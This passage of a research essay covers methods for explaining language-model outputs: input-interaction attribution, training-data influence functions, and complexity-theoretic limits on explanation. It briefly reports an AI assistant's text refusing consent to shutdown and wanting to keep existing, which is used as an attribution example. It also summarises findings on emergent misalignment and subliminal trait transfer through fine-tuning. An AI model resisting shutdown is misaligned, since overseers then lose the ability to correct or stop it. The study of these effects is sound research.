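They also used the new method to explain a wrong answer. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever may strain a muscle. When asked whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed this answer to the two occurrences of "trolley". The new method found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever",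 which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too, so they trained decision trees, which tend to pick up such nested patterns, to imitate the language model on masked inputs. Their inputs included film reviews of 256 to 512 words and sets of 64 to 128 sentences. As they added runs, the additive approximation stopped improving while the tree-based one kept improving, which is fairly direct evidence that the interactions are real.

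It is still not known how the number of runs needed grows with the length of the input. Butler and colleagues gave each method a number of runs proportional to *n* log₂ *n*, on the rough assumption that the number of important combinations grows with the input. Under that assumption, an input ten times as long needs more than ten times as many runs. Either way, the number of runs grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

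The inputs in these tests are also short by current standards. Wang and colleagues say that the context windows of language models, the most text a model can take in at once, range from thousands to millions of tokens. One can divide a million tokens into 1,000 pieces and attribute the response to those, but each piece then has 1,000 tokens, so pointing to one is a vague explanation. Searching within the important pieces helps, but each additional run on such a long prompt takes a lot of computation.

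The scores also do not answer some contrastive questions. ContextCite, for example, measures how much each sentence favours the actual response over all others combined, so it does not explain why the model wrote "water" rather than "tea". To find that out, a user would have to compare the probabilities of those two responses. Deleting a sentence also shows only what the model would have done without it, not what it would have done had the sentence been different.

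### What a person can do with the result

A computer can find 200 important combinations among an astronomical number of candidates, but people can keep only a few variables in mind at once. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 combinations to reproduce the model's behaviour well in two of their tasks. Both groups that developed these methods concede that interactions are hard for people to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal (2026)* adds that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotators, who marked relevant text without indicating how its parts combine.

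Jenna Burrell described this problem in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), before language models took in whole books. She distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and mathematical optimisation in many dimensions does not match the way people reason. The third remains even if an expert has the code and the data, because nothing in training makes the weights correspond to reasons a person would give. One of her examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into such recognisable parts. Burrell also argues that the data and the code may each be easy to understand, and that the complexity comes from how they work together.

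Her account suggests that people could struggle with a model long before a computer does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested something close to this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using an additive model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences in behaviour were therefore due to how the researchers presented the model.

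In the first two experiments, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. So eight features were enough to make a fully disclosed model's output hard for people to predict, even though none of the features interacted.

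Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow its advice more closely. Their price estimates were no closer to the predictions of the transparent two-feature model than to those of the eight-feature black box, although copying the model would have made their estimates for typical apartments more accurate on average. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after making their own, and there was again no significant difference between the two versions.

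Transparency did harm when people needed to notice the model's errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw a black box. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted participants from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they explicitly warned some participants that the layout was unusual, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. There was also no difference in the third experiment, in which people studied each apartment and made their own estimate before they saw the model.

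The participants were lay people recruited online, and all the models were linear, so we cannot tell from these results how an engineer would cope with a thousand interacting features. The increase from two features to eight is also tiny compared with the growth Lanovaz has in mind. Seeing the weights made the main difference to whether people caught the errors, and the number of features did not seem to have much effect.

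Text brings the number of features closer to that of real systems. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a program would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One of the programs was an additive model with a weight for each word. Participants who had seen the weights on practice reviews predicted its labels for new ones correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who had not, where chance was 50%. Seeing the weights helped more when participants edited new reviews to make the program less confident. Those who had seen them lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. Apparently they had learned some of the words that mattered but could not add up the effects of all the words in a review.

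## Explaining a response by the data the machine learned from

The lender's machine subtracts twice the debt because of the past borrowers it learned from. An applicant who accepts that her debt was too high might still ask which borrowers made debt count so heavily, and whether the machine would have referred her if one of them had not been in the records. The bank could check this if it had only a few hundred borrowers, but language models learn from far more data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents in the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

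### Leaving one example out

One way to explain a response is to ask whether a particular training example caused it, that is, whether the response would have differed without that example. The most direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to delete the example, train the model again and give it the same input. Testing each of a million documents this way takes a million training runs. Each run also takes longer with more data, so the total computation grows with roughly the square of the number of documents. A training set ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much computation.

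Retraining a model without a document can also give a misleading measure of that document's influence. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting one leaves the other 49, so all fifty could get scores near zero even if the model learned the fact from them. The training program also usually picks the initial parameters and the order of the examples at random, so a retrained model may respond differently from the old one even if nobody changed the data.

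Because of this randomness, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes between how new models trained without the example would respond on average and how this particular model would have responded if it had been trained without it. To isolate the effect on the particular model, the method keeps the initial parameters and the order of the examples fixed, so that only the change in data can affect the response. Someone who wants to explain a response that a chatbot has already given presumably cares about that chatbot, not about the average of the models that the same training process could have produced.

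### The influence function

Statisticians have long had a shortcut for simple models. They calculate how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more or less, without training again. The influence of a training example *z* on some quantity *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂),

where θ̂ stands for the trained parameters and *f* is whatever we want to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of a response. *L*(*z*, θ̂) is the model's error on the example. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast that error would change if one changed each parameter a little, and ∇*f* does the same for the response. *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average error over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse converts the pull of one example into an actual shift of the parameters, which is small where the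 other examples hold them firmly in place. With *N* training examples, adding a copy of *z* changes *f* by about *I*(*z*)/*N*, and removing *z* changes it by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

Suppose a model learns a single number, the average debt of 100 borrowers, by minimising half the squared distance to each debt. The average is 20, and one borrower had a debt of 119. The gradient of the error for this borrower is 20 − 119 = −99, the Hessian is 1, and *f* is the average itself, so the influence is 99. The formula predicts that removing the borrower will lower the average by 0.99, to 19.01, which is close to the true new average of 19.

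The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest possible error and that only one such set exists. Neither is true of large networks, because many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well and engineers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse. It also has a row and a column for every parameter, so for 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

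Researchers get around this by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved approximation, but this changes what the formula estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that the modified formula approximates the effect of fitting *z* more closely while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs near their current values. They expect this estimate to miss larger reorganisations of the network during training.

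Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. In 2022, Ilyas and others introduced datamodels, which predict a model's output directly from which examples are in its training set. Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied them to a model with 52 billion, mainly by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time.

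### Influential passages in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared the training passages that most influenced the same text in models of different sizes. In one text, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with this text but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had got used to "existing under their own authority".

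For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words with the assistant's reply, but like the reply, both are about wanting to go on living.

This is one way growth could make explanations harder to use. It is easy to see why a passage containing "continue existing" might make those words more likely, but the passage about the man in the desert needs interpretation, and people who look for a theme in a list of passages will often find one. The comparison is also imperfect because the assistant that wrote the reply was larger than the models in the study and, unlike them, had been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

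### Checking the estimates against retraining

Retraining the models to check the estimates would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with the modified quantity that the adjusted formula approximates. The comparison shows that the approximation works, but not that deleting a passage would have the predicted effect.

The usual test of these predictions is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and measure how its error on a test input changes. They repeat this with many random subsets and compare the ranking of the actual changes with the predicted ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and guessing would score 0.

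Influence estimates often do badly when researchers check them like this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting data. The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) scored at most 0.11 on a small language model, even after a wide search for good settings.

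MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, does much better. It works backwards through every training update to compute how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected the final model. When they removed 1% of the data, it scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where existing methods reached 0.25, and 0.97 on a language model with two billion parameters. The scores fell as they removed more data, because the combined effect of the deleted examples was no longer the sum of their individual effects.

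Tracing each response requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as the original training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by tracing weighted combinations of many responses at once and estimating the individual influences from the results.

The two-billion-parameter test covered only fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that they had trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 updates, the intermediate numbers grew so large that the computer could not represent 45% of the scores. Capping those numbers fixed the overflow, but the scores then agreed with the results of retraining barely better than chance. Over stretches of 100 updates, they agreed very well.

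| Source | Model | Training that the method covered | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier | Full run | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Language model, 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million | 100 updates at a time | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million | Full run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
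| *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* | Language model, 14 million | Fine-tuning | 0.11 at best |

Even an accurate ranking may hold for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same examples with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings never exceeded 0.09. *Small edits, large models* (2026) also warns that MAGIC scores depend on the order in which the model encounters the documents. So a ranking can explain why one model responds as it does but be of little use for predicting how the same documents would affect the next model.

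Results for whole groups of examples were more stable. Lee and colleagues deleted one type of arithmetic data at a time and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. When they deleted simple facts such as "412 + 6 = 418", it solved 126. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

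### Looking for the source of a fact

Facts should be the easiest case, because we can say in advance what the right documents would look like. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught it each fact. A popular method called TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. A version of the method that Grosse and colleagues used fell from 70% to 45%.

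The methods themselves caused much of this problem. The relevant evidence was in a few words of each document, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. The methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents when they used a different measure of error and counted only the highest-scoring words. A simple search for matching words also did well throughout, because the made-up names were distinctive.

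With real facts, it is less clear which documents are the right ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences they could find that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that named only one part. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested, and the second still got about 400 of these right. Their filter may have missed some ways of naming a place, and models can also guess correctly from related facts.

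For the facts that did depend on the deleted sentences, only 19% of the top ten sentences picked out by influence functions named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one. The sentences that named one part may still have influenced the answer, because a model that has often read about Paris could be more inclined to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital.

Sindlinger and colleagues also specified a foil, which most attribution studies leave out. They subtracted each training example's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. For "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself", ranking the examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant grammar. Even with the foil, at most 30% of the top ten examples for the largest model contained the construction, though others offered indirect support, such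 as "the boy hurt his knee".

OLMoTrace searches a model's full training data for passages that match parts of its response word for word, rather than estimating each document's influence on the response. A sorted index lets it do this in about 4.5 seconds per response. It can show, for example, where a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle appeared in the training data. A match is not evidence that the document caused the response (Liu et al.). Exact matching also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests on computer code, renaming variables alone made exact matching ineffective for stretches longer than 15 tokens.

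### Does knowing the data make behaviour predictable?

Even a complete record of the training data may not reveal what a model will do. In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave on unrelated tasks in ways its makers would not want. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned responses rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who had read the financial examples would probably have predicted reckless advice about money. If they knew of Betley's experiment, they might also have expected misaligned responses on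 other subjects, but they would have learned to expect this from the experiment, not the examples.

The effect also varies across questions, and this seems to depend partly on the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a question could help predict how misaligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. This similarity is consistent with the model having learned a general change in behaviour rather than one confined to finance, but does not prove it.

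Earlier training can matter just as much for ordinary skills. Lee and colleagues gave the same arithmetic training to two models, one previously trained on code and the other on web text. The model trained on code then solved 130 of 200 problems, while the other solved 26.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and others (2025) instructed one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and others found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also showed it in a smaller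 open one.

The influence formula allows this because it compares gradients, not topics. A list of numbers can influence an answer about cats if it shifts the parameters on which that answer depends. The formula does not explain why these numbers do so. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA accounts for the results on OpenAI's models. Whatever the cause, reading the training data would not have been enough to spot the trait.

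### When no short list explains the response

The model in the first section gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08. At a temperature of 1, it must have scored "Canberra" about 2.4 higher than "Sydney". Suppose this difference is the sum of equal contributions from a million documents. Deleting all of them would make the two cities equally likely, but deleting any hundred would leave the probability of "Canberra" at 0.900 to three decimal places.

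Grosse and colleagues found that influence was quite concentrated but still spread over many passages. On their scale, a passage has an influence of 1 if adding another copy of it to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. None of the eight responses they plotted had a passage that reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. With ten million passages, that 1% is 100,000 passages, far more than anyone will read.

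Larger models may depend less on any single training passage, though the evidence for this is slight. One example is a text about a bad bargain between two parts of an AI system. For the smallest model, adding another copy of an influential passage to the training data would nearly double the text's probability. For the largest model, another copy of the top passage would raise it by about 13%.

A short list of examples can explain some responses. Each tweet that Tay repeated on command can be explained by one user's message. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with planted errors, such as training examples that replace Italy with Canada. Removing the ten most influential examples for each name and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often, and attribution methods chose better examples to remove than simpler baselines did. These methods are probably most useful for finding bad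 data of this kind.

Training data cannot explain every contrast, however. If the lender refuses one applicant and refers another on the same day, both responses come from the same model and the same records of past borrowers. By Lipton's difference condition, those records cannot explain why the machine treated the two applicants differently, so the explanation has to come from the applicants' forms. The records could explain why this lender refused the first applicant while another lender, with the same formula but different records, referred her.

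We can sometimes explain a response even when its influences are spread across many training examples. Even if the lender had learned from ten million borrowers, one sentence about how debt compares with income would summarise all their records, because the model has only two parameters and people know what both mean. Nobody knows which summary of the training documents would explain a language model's reply about being shut down. Researchers can test a proposed summary by deleting whole categories of data and retraining, but they first have to think of the right categories.

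## What happens to explanation as the algorithm grows more complex

More training data may not make a machine's responses much harder to explain, as long as the trained model stays as simple as the two-parameter lender. But Lanovaz also argues that machines run more complex algorithms every year. "Complex" can refer to at least four quantities, which do not always grow together.

### Four measures of complexity

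People most often quote the number of parameters as a measure of a model's complexity. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 671 billion for V3, a language model it released in December 2024. But a network may not need all its parameters. Sarkar (2022) mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* This is the idea that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone.

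We can also count the operations a machine performs for one response. DeepSeek's model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, that is roughly 74 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 2,300 years to compute a single token.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a learning machine's function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, however long that program takes to run. It depends only on which response the machine gives to each input, not on how engineers built it. No general method can calculate it, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper bound.

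Finally, a machine's responses can vary across inputs in more or less intricate ways. A decision tree is a flow chart that checks one entry of the form at a time, and each path through it ends in a response, called a leaf. One measure of this variation is the number of leaves in the smallest tree that reproduces the machine's responses.

Suppose a network with 70 billion parameters refuses every applicant. It performs billions of operations each time, but a one-line program would give the same responses. "It always refuses" is a complete global explanation. However, if an applicant asks why it refused her, nothing on her form can explain the refusal, because no change to the form would have helped. The explanation has to come from the network's parameters or training. Someone also has to discover that the network always refuses, which a thousand refusals in a row would suggest but not prove.

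The lender that approves applicants with an even number of yes answers also has a very short program. But with 30 questions, its smallest decision tree has about 1.07 billion leaves, because every path must include every question. A lender that tossed a coin for each possible form and stored the results in a table would be the opposite case. It would need only one look-up to respond, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the table could replace it. Any particular refusal could still be explained briefly by saying that the coin came up tails for that form.

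### A short program with no known shortcut

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a program that repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new colour is black when the cell or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new colour is black only when the cell and its right neighbour are both white.

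When the rule starts from a single black cell, the centre cell at successive steps is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, continuing without an obvious pattern. MathWorld describes the rule as chaotic and notes that the software Mathematica used it to generate random integers before version 6.0.

Finding the colour of Rule 30's centre cell after *n* steps by running the rule takes about *n*² updates of single cells, or a trillion for a million steps. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Stephen Wolfram asks whether any shortcut takes fewer than about *n* operations. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Rule 30 appears to be irreducible, but Wolfram posed the prize question because he had no proof.

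| Machine | Parameters or stored entries | Operations for one response | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that always refuses | 70 billion | About 140 billion | One line |
| Lender that approves even counts | None | About 30 | One line |
| Table of coin tosses for 30 questions | 1.07 billion | One look-up | About 1.07 billion bits |
| Rule 30 after a million steps | None | About a trillion | A few lines |

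A cell's colour can be easy to explain even when it is hard to predict. Suppose someone asks why a cell is black rather than white after a million steps on an unlimited row. A correct answer can always mention just one cell of the first row. If the cell a million places to the left had started with the opposite colour, this one would be white. This is because changing a cell's left neighbour always reverses the cell's new colour. A change to that distant cell therefore moves one place to the right at each step, and it arrives before its other effects can cancel it.

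This is the shortest possible kind of contrastive reason, and it doesn't help anyone predict the colour. It also has the same form for every cell, so it would be useless to someone trying to understand the pattern.

A short program may also be impossible for another machine to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the state of rows of 64 cells after 48 steps under three such rules. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, made no progress on Rule 30, and kept improving on Rule 54 with more compute. The programs for the three rules are practically the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot account for the difference.

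### Explanation as a simpler function

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove limits on explanation. He treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to responses, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that gives approximately the same responses. If *K*(*g*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *g*, then the explanation error for a limit of *k* bits is

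ε(*k*) = min *E*(*f*, *g*) over all *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*,

the smallest error that any explanation within the limit can achieve. Rao measures the error *E* in two ways. The worst-case error is the largest difference between *f* and *g* on any input. The expected error is the average difference, weighted by how often each input occurs.

His central result is that an error-free explanation is as complex as the model. For the worst-case error, this follows because an explanation *g* that matches the model *f* on every input is the same function, so they have the same shortest program. Any explanation with a shorter program must therefore be wrong about at least one input.

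The error in a simpler explanation may not matter much in practice, because the explanation may be wrong about only one input. Suppose a lender asks 30 yes-or-no questions, approves homeowners and refuses everyone else, except that it reverses its decision for one arbitrary combination of answers. Specifying that exception takes about 30 bits. An explanation that omits it is simpler than the model and wrong about one of the 1.07 billion possible combinations of answers.

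The theorem also concerns the length of the shortest program, not the number of parameters. The network that always refuses has an error-free three-word explanation, and another 70 billion parameters would not lengthen that explanation. Lanovaz's claim would follow from the theorem only if machines' *functions* became more complex as the machines grew, and if people needed error-free explanations.

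Rao makes a much stronger claim about random functions, such as the table of coin tosses, but it is wrong. He argues that nearly all of them cannot be explained, because any explanation even a little shorter than the table is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that lists 90% of the table and answers "no" for the rest would be about 10% shorter than the table and wrong about only 5% of the inputs. Rao's calculation underestimates how many explanations of nearly full length there are. It does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so random functions are hard to explain briefly.

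### Inputs that never occur

Rao claims that the central result also holds for the expected error. Suppose the lender's thirtieth question asks whether the applicant is under 18, and no minor ever applies. The lender refuses every adult, and for minors it follows a table of coin tosses with about 537 million entries. The shortest program for this model must contain the whole table. The simpler explanation "it always refuses" is correct for every submitted form, so its expected error is zero. This contradicts Rao's lemma that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error.

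The mistake in Rao's proof is in the part about inputs that never occur. He replaces the model's responses to these inputs with simple ones, which gives a simpler function. He then argues that a description of this function, plus corrections for the changed responses, would specify the original model and be shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible. But that description is shorter only if the corrections are short, and here they would take about 537 million bits.

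The lemma is easy to repair by replacing the model's own shortest program with the shortest program that agrees with the model on every input that occurs. An explanation with no expected error must be at least as long as that program. The repaired lemma, however, allows a complex model to have a simple error-free explanation.

Almost all possible sequences of tokens are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so a language model's responses to them could be extremely intricate without making its responses to real prompts any harder to explain. But it is hard to predict which inputs will occur. Microsoft's engineers, for example, did not expect the messages that their chatbot Tay received on its first day.

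### Smooth functions and local explanations

Rao also studies models that output a number, such as a credit score, that changes only gradually as the input changes. A model is Lipschitz with constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *s* changes the output by at most *L* × *s*.

One can explain any such model by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing the output at the centre of each. Suppose there are *d* features, each between 0 and 1, and the explanation may be off by at most δ. Rao shows that dividing each side of this space into at least *L*√*d* / (2δ) parts is enough. With *m* parts per side, the list has *m*ᵈ entries. If *L* is 1 and δ is 0.1, it needs 64 entries for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

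This shows that such a list is long enough, but a shorter explanation might also work. Rao nevertheless concludes that explanations of Lipschitz functions grow exponentially with the number of features, and gives a lower bound that is supposed to hold for every such function. A model that always outputs 0.5 is a counterexample, because that single number explains it completely, however many features it has.

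Some smooth functions need exponentially long explanations. Suppose we start with a flat function and add a small bump to each cube, pointing either up or down. With a trillion cubes, this gives two to the power of a trillion possible functions, and there are too few short programs to approximate them all. A model trained on real data may be nothing like these functions. In the attribution experiments on long inputs, for example, a few hundred combinations of words often reproduced much of a model's behaviour.

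Real data may also occupy only a small part of the input space. Rao gives the example of inputs with 1,000 features that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The exponent in his bound is then 10 instead of 1,000, but a list of ten-dimensional cubes could still have a trillion entries.

A local explanation has to match the model only near one input. A global explanation also works there, so a local one never has to be longer. Rao argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. This is correct for very small neighbourhoods. If *L* is 1, everyone within a distance of 0.1 from an applicant has a score within 0.1 of hers, so her score is enough to explain theirs. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao proposes a program that finds the right cube and returns its value, but he does not count the bits needed to store or compute all the cubes' values.

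A very small neighbourhood is also of little use to an applicant who wants a contrastive explanation of why the lender refused her rather than approving her. If her score is 0.3 and the lender approves scores above 0.6, nobody whose score is within 0.1 of hers gets approval. Learning that similar people had similar scores doesn't answer her question. The explanation has to reach at least as far as the nearest approved application.

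### When the right response is itself complex

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. Leaving out small terms and measuring lengths in bits, they prove that

length of the explanation + log₂(1 / *Q*(*y* | *x*)) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*).

*Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to input *x*, and *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that one could use it to calculate the model's exact probabilities for that input. The proof compresses *y* into the explanation and a short code that picks *y* out of the probable responses. Together these amount to a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length is at least *C*(*y* | *x*).

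Suppose the correct answer to a question is a password of 1,000 random bits, and the model gives it with a probability of one half. Encoding the answer using the model's probabilities then takes one bit, so the explanation of the model must contain about 999. Suzuki and Wang conclude that no model can perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

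For a single response, though, their inequality never requires a local explanation much longer than the response itself, because a program that prints the response need not be much longer than it. A refusal is one of two possible responses, so a very short program can print it, however complicated the lender's reasons. By their definition, "it refuses this applicant with probability 1" is completely faithful, although it gives her no reason for the refusal.

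The inequality constrains global explanations more than local ones, because a global explanation has to cover every input and so must be about as long as the longest local explanation any input requires. Even for global explanations, Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they do not calculate how much shorter an explanation could be if it were only approximately faithful, and that they ignore the time it would take to use an explanation.

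### A description that explains no move

Ignoring time has strange consequences in the case of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing only against itself. Finzi and his colleagues point out that the rules of chess and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting network is large and plays better than any human.

We can describe AlphaZero's network by writing down the rules of the game, the training program and the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Anyone who runs the program from this description on the same kind of computer will get the same parameters. The network's Kolmogorov complexity can therefore be no greater than the length of the description, which might fill only a few pages of code. By Rao's definition, the description is an error-free explanation of every move AlphaZero makes.

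A chess player can't learn from the short description of AlphaZero why it moved a knight rather than a bishop. If she runs the program for thousands of hours on specialised chips, she will only get a copy of the network that makes the same move. Almost all the difficulty is in the computation that the description leaves to be done. AlphaZero is therefore a clear counterexample to Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function.

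Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity. They look for the shortest description of some data that a computer can use within a time limit, and divide that description into a model and whatever the model cannot predict. Epiplexity is the size of the model. They estimate that Rule 54 has a lot of epiplexity, while Rule 15 has little because it is so simple and Rule 30 has little because the networks found nothing to learn.

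This may be closer to what people mean when they say there is a lot to understand. But the estimates depend on what neural networks can learn, and a pattern that a network learns easily may still make no sense to a person.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tried to measure people's own limits by counting operations. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability) and a very small neural network. The models classified invented data with two, three or five features.

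Participants first calculated each model's response to an input, following step-by-step instructions. They then saw the input with one number changed and had to say what the model would do. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blank form for repeating them. Guessing or assuming that the change made no difference would give 50% on either task.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
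|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did not predict the neural network's output on the changed inputs significantly better than by guessing. This second task is close to counterfactual simulatability, except that participants relied on their own calculation instead of an explanation. It seems many people could follow a network's arithmetic without learning how the network would respond to a slightly different input.

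Participants took longer as the number of operations grew, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. They consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. Even a small model today needs many times that number.

The evidence that operations themselves cause the errors is weaker. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. The neural networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of model type. Some participants may also have misunderstood the instructions for the two arithmetic tasks.

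Another advantage of decision trees is that the work depends on the input. In one example, a tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another because the second follows a longer path. A tree could have a million leaves and still reach some of its responses after five questions. A person can explain such a response by reading out the five answers, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. The total number of operations is therefore a poor guide to how long a contrastive explanation has to be, though it is a better guide to how long it takes to check the response by hand, as the participants did. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues, in which people predicted the outputs of a model with two features better than those of one with eight, used no such step-by-step calculations.

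### Simpler models or fewer explanations

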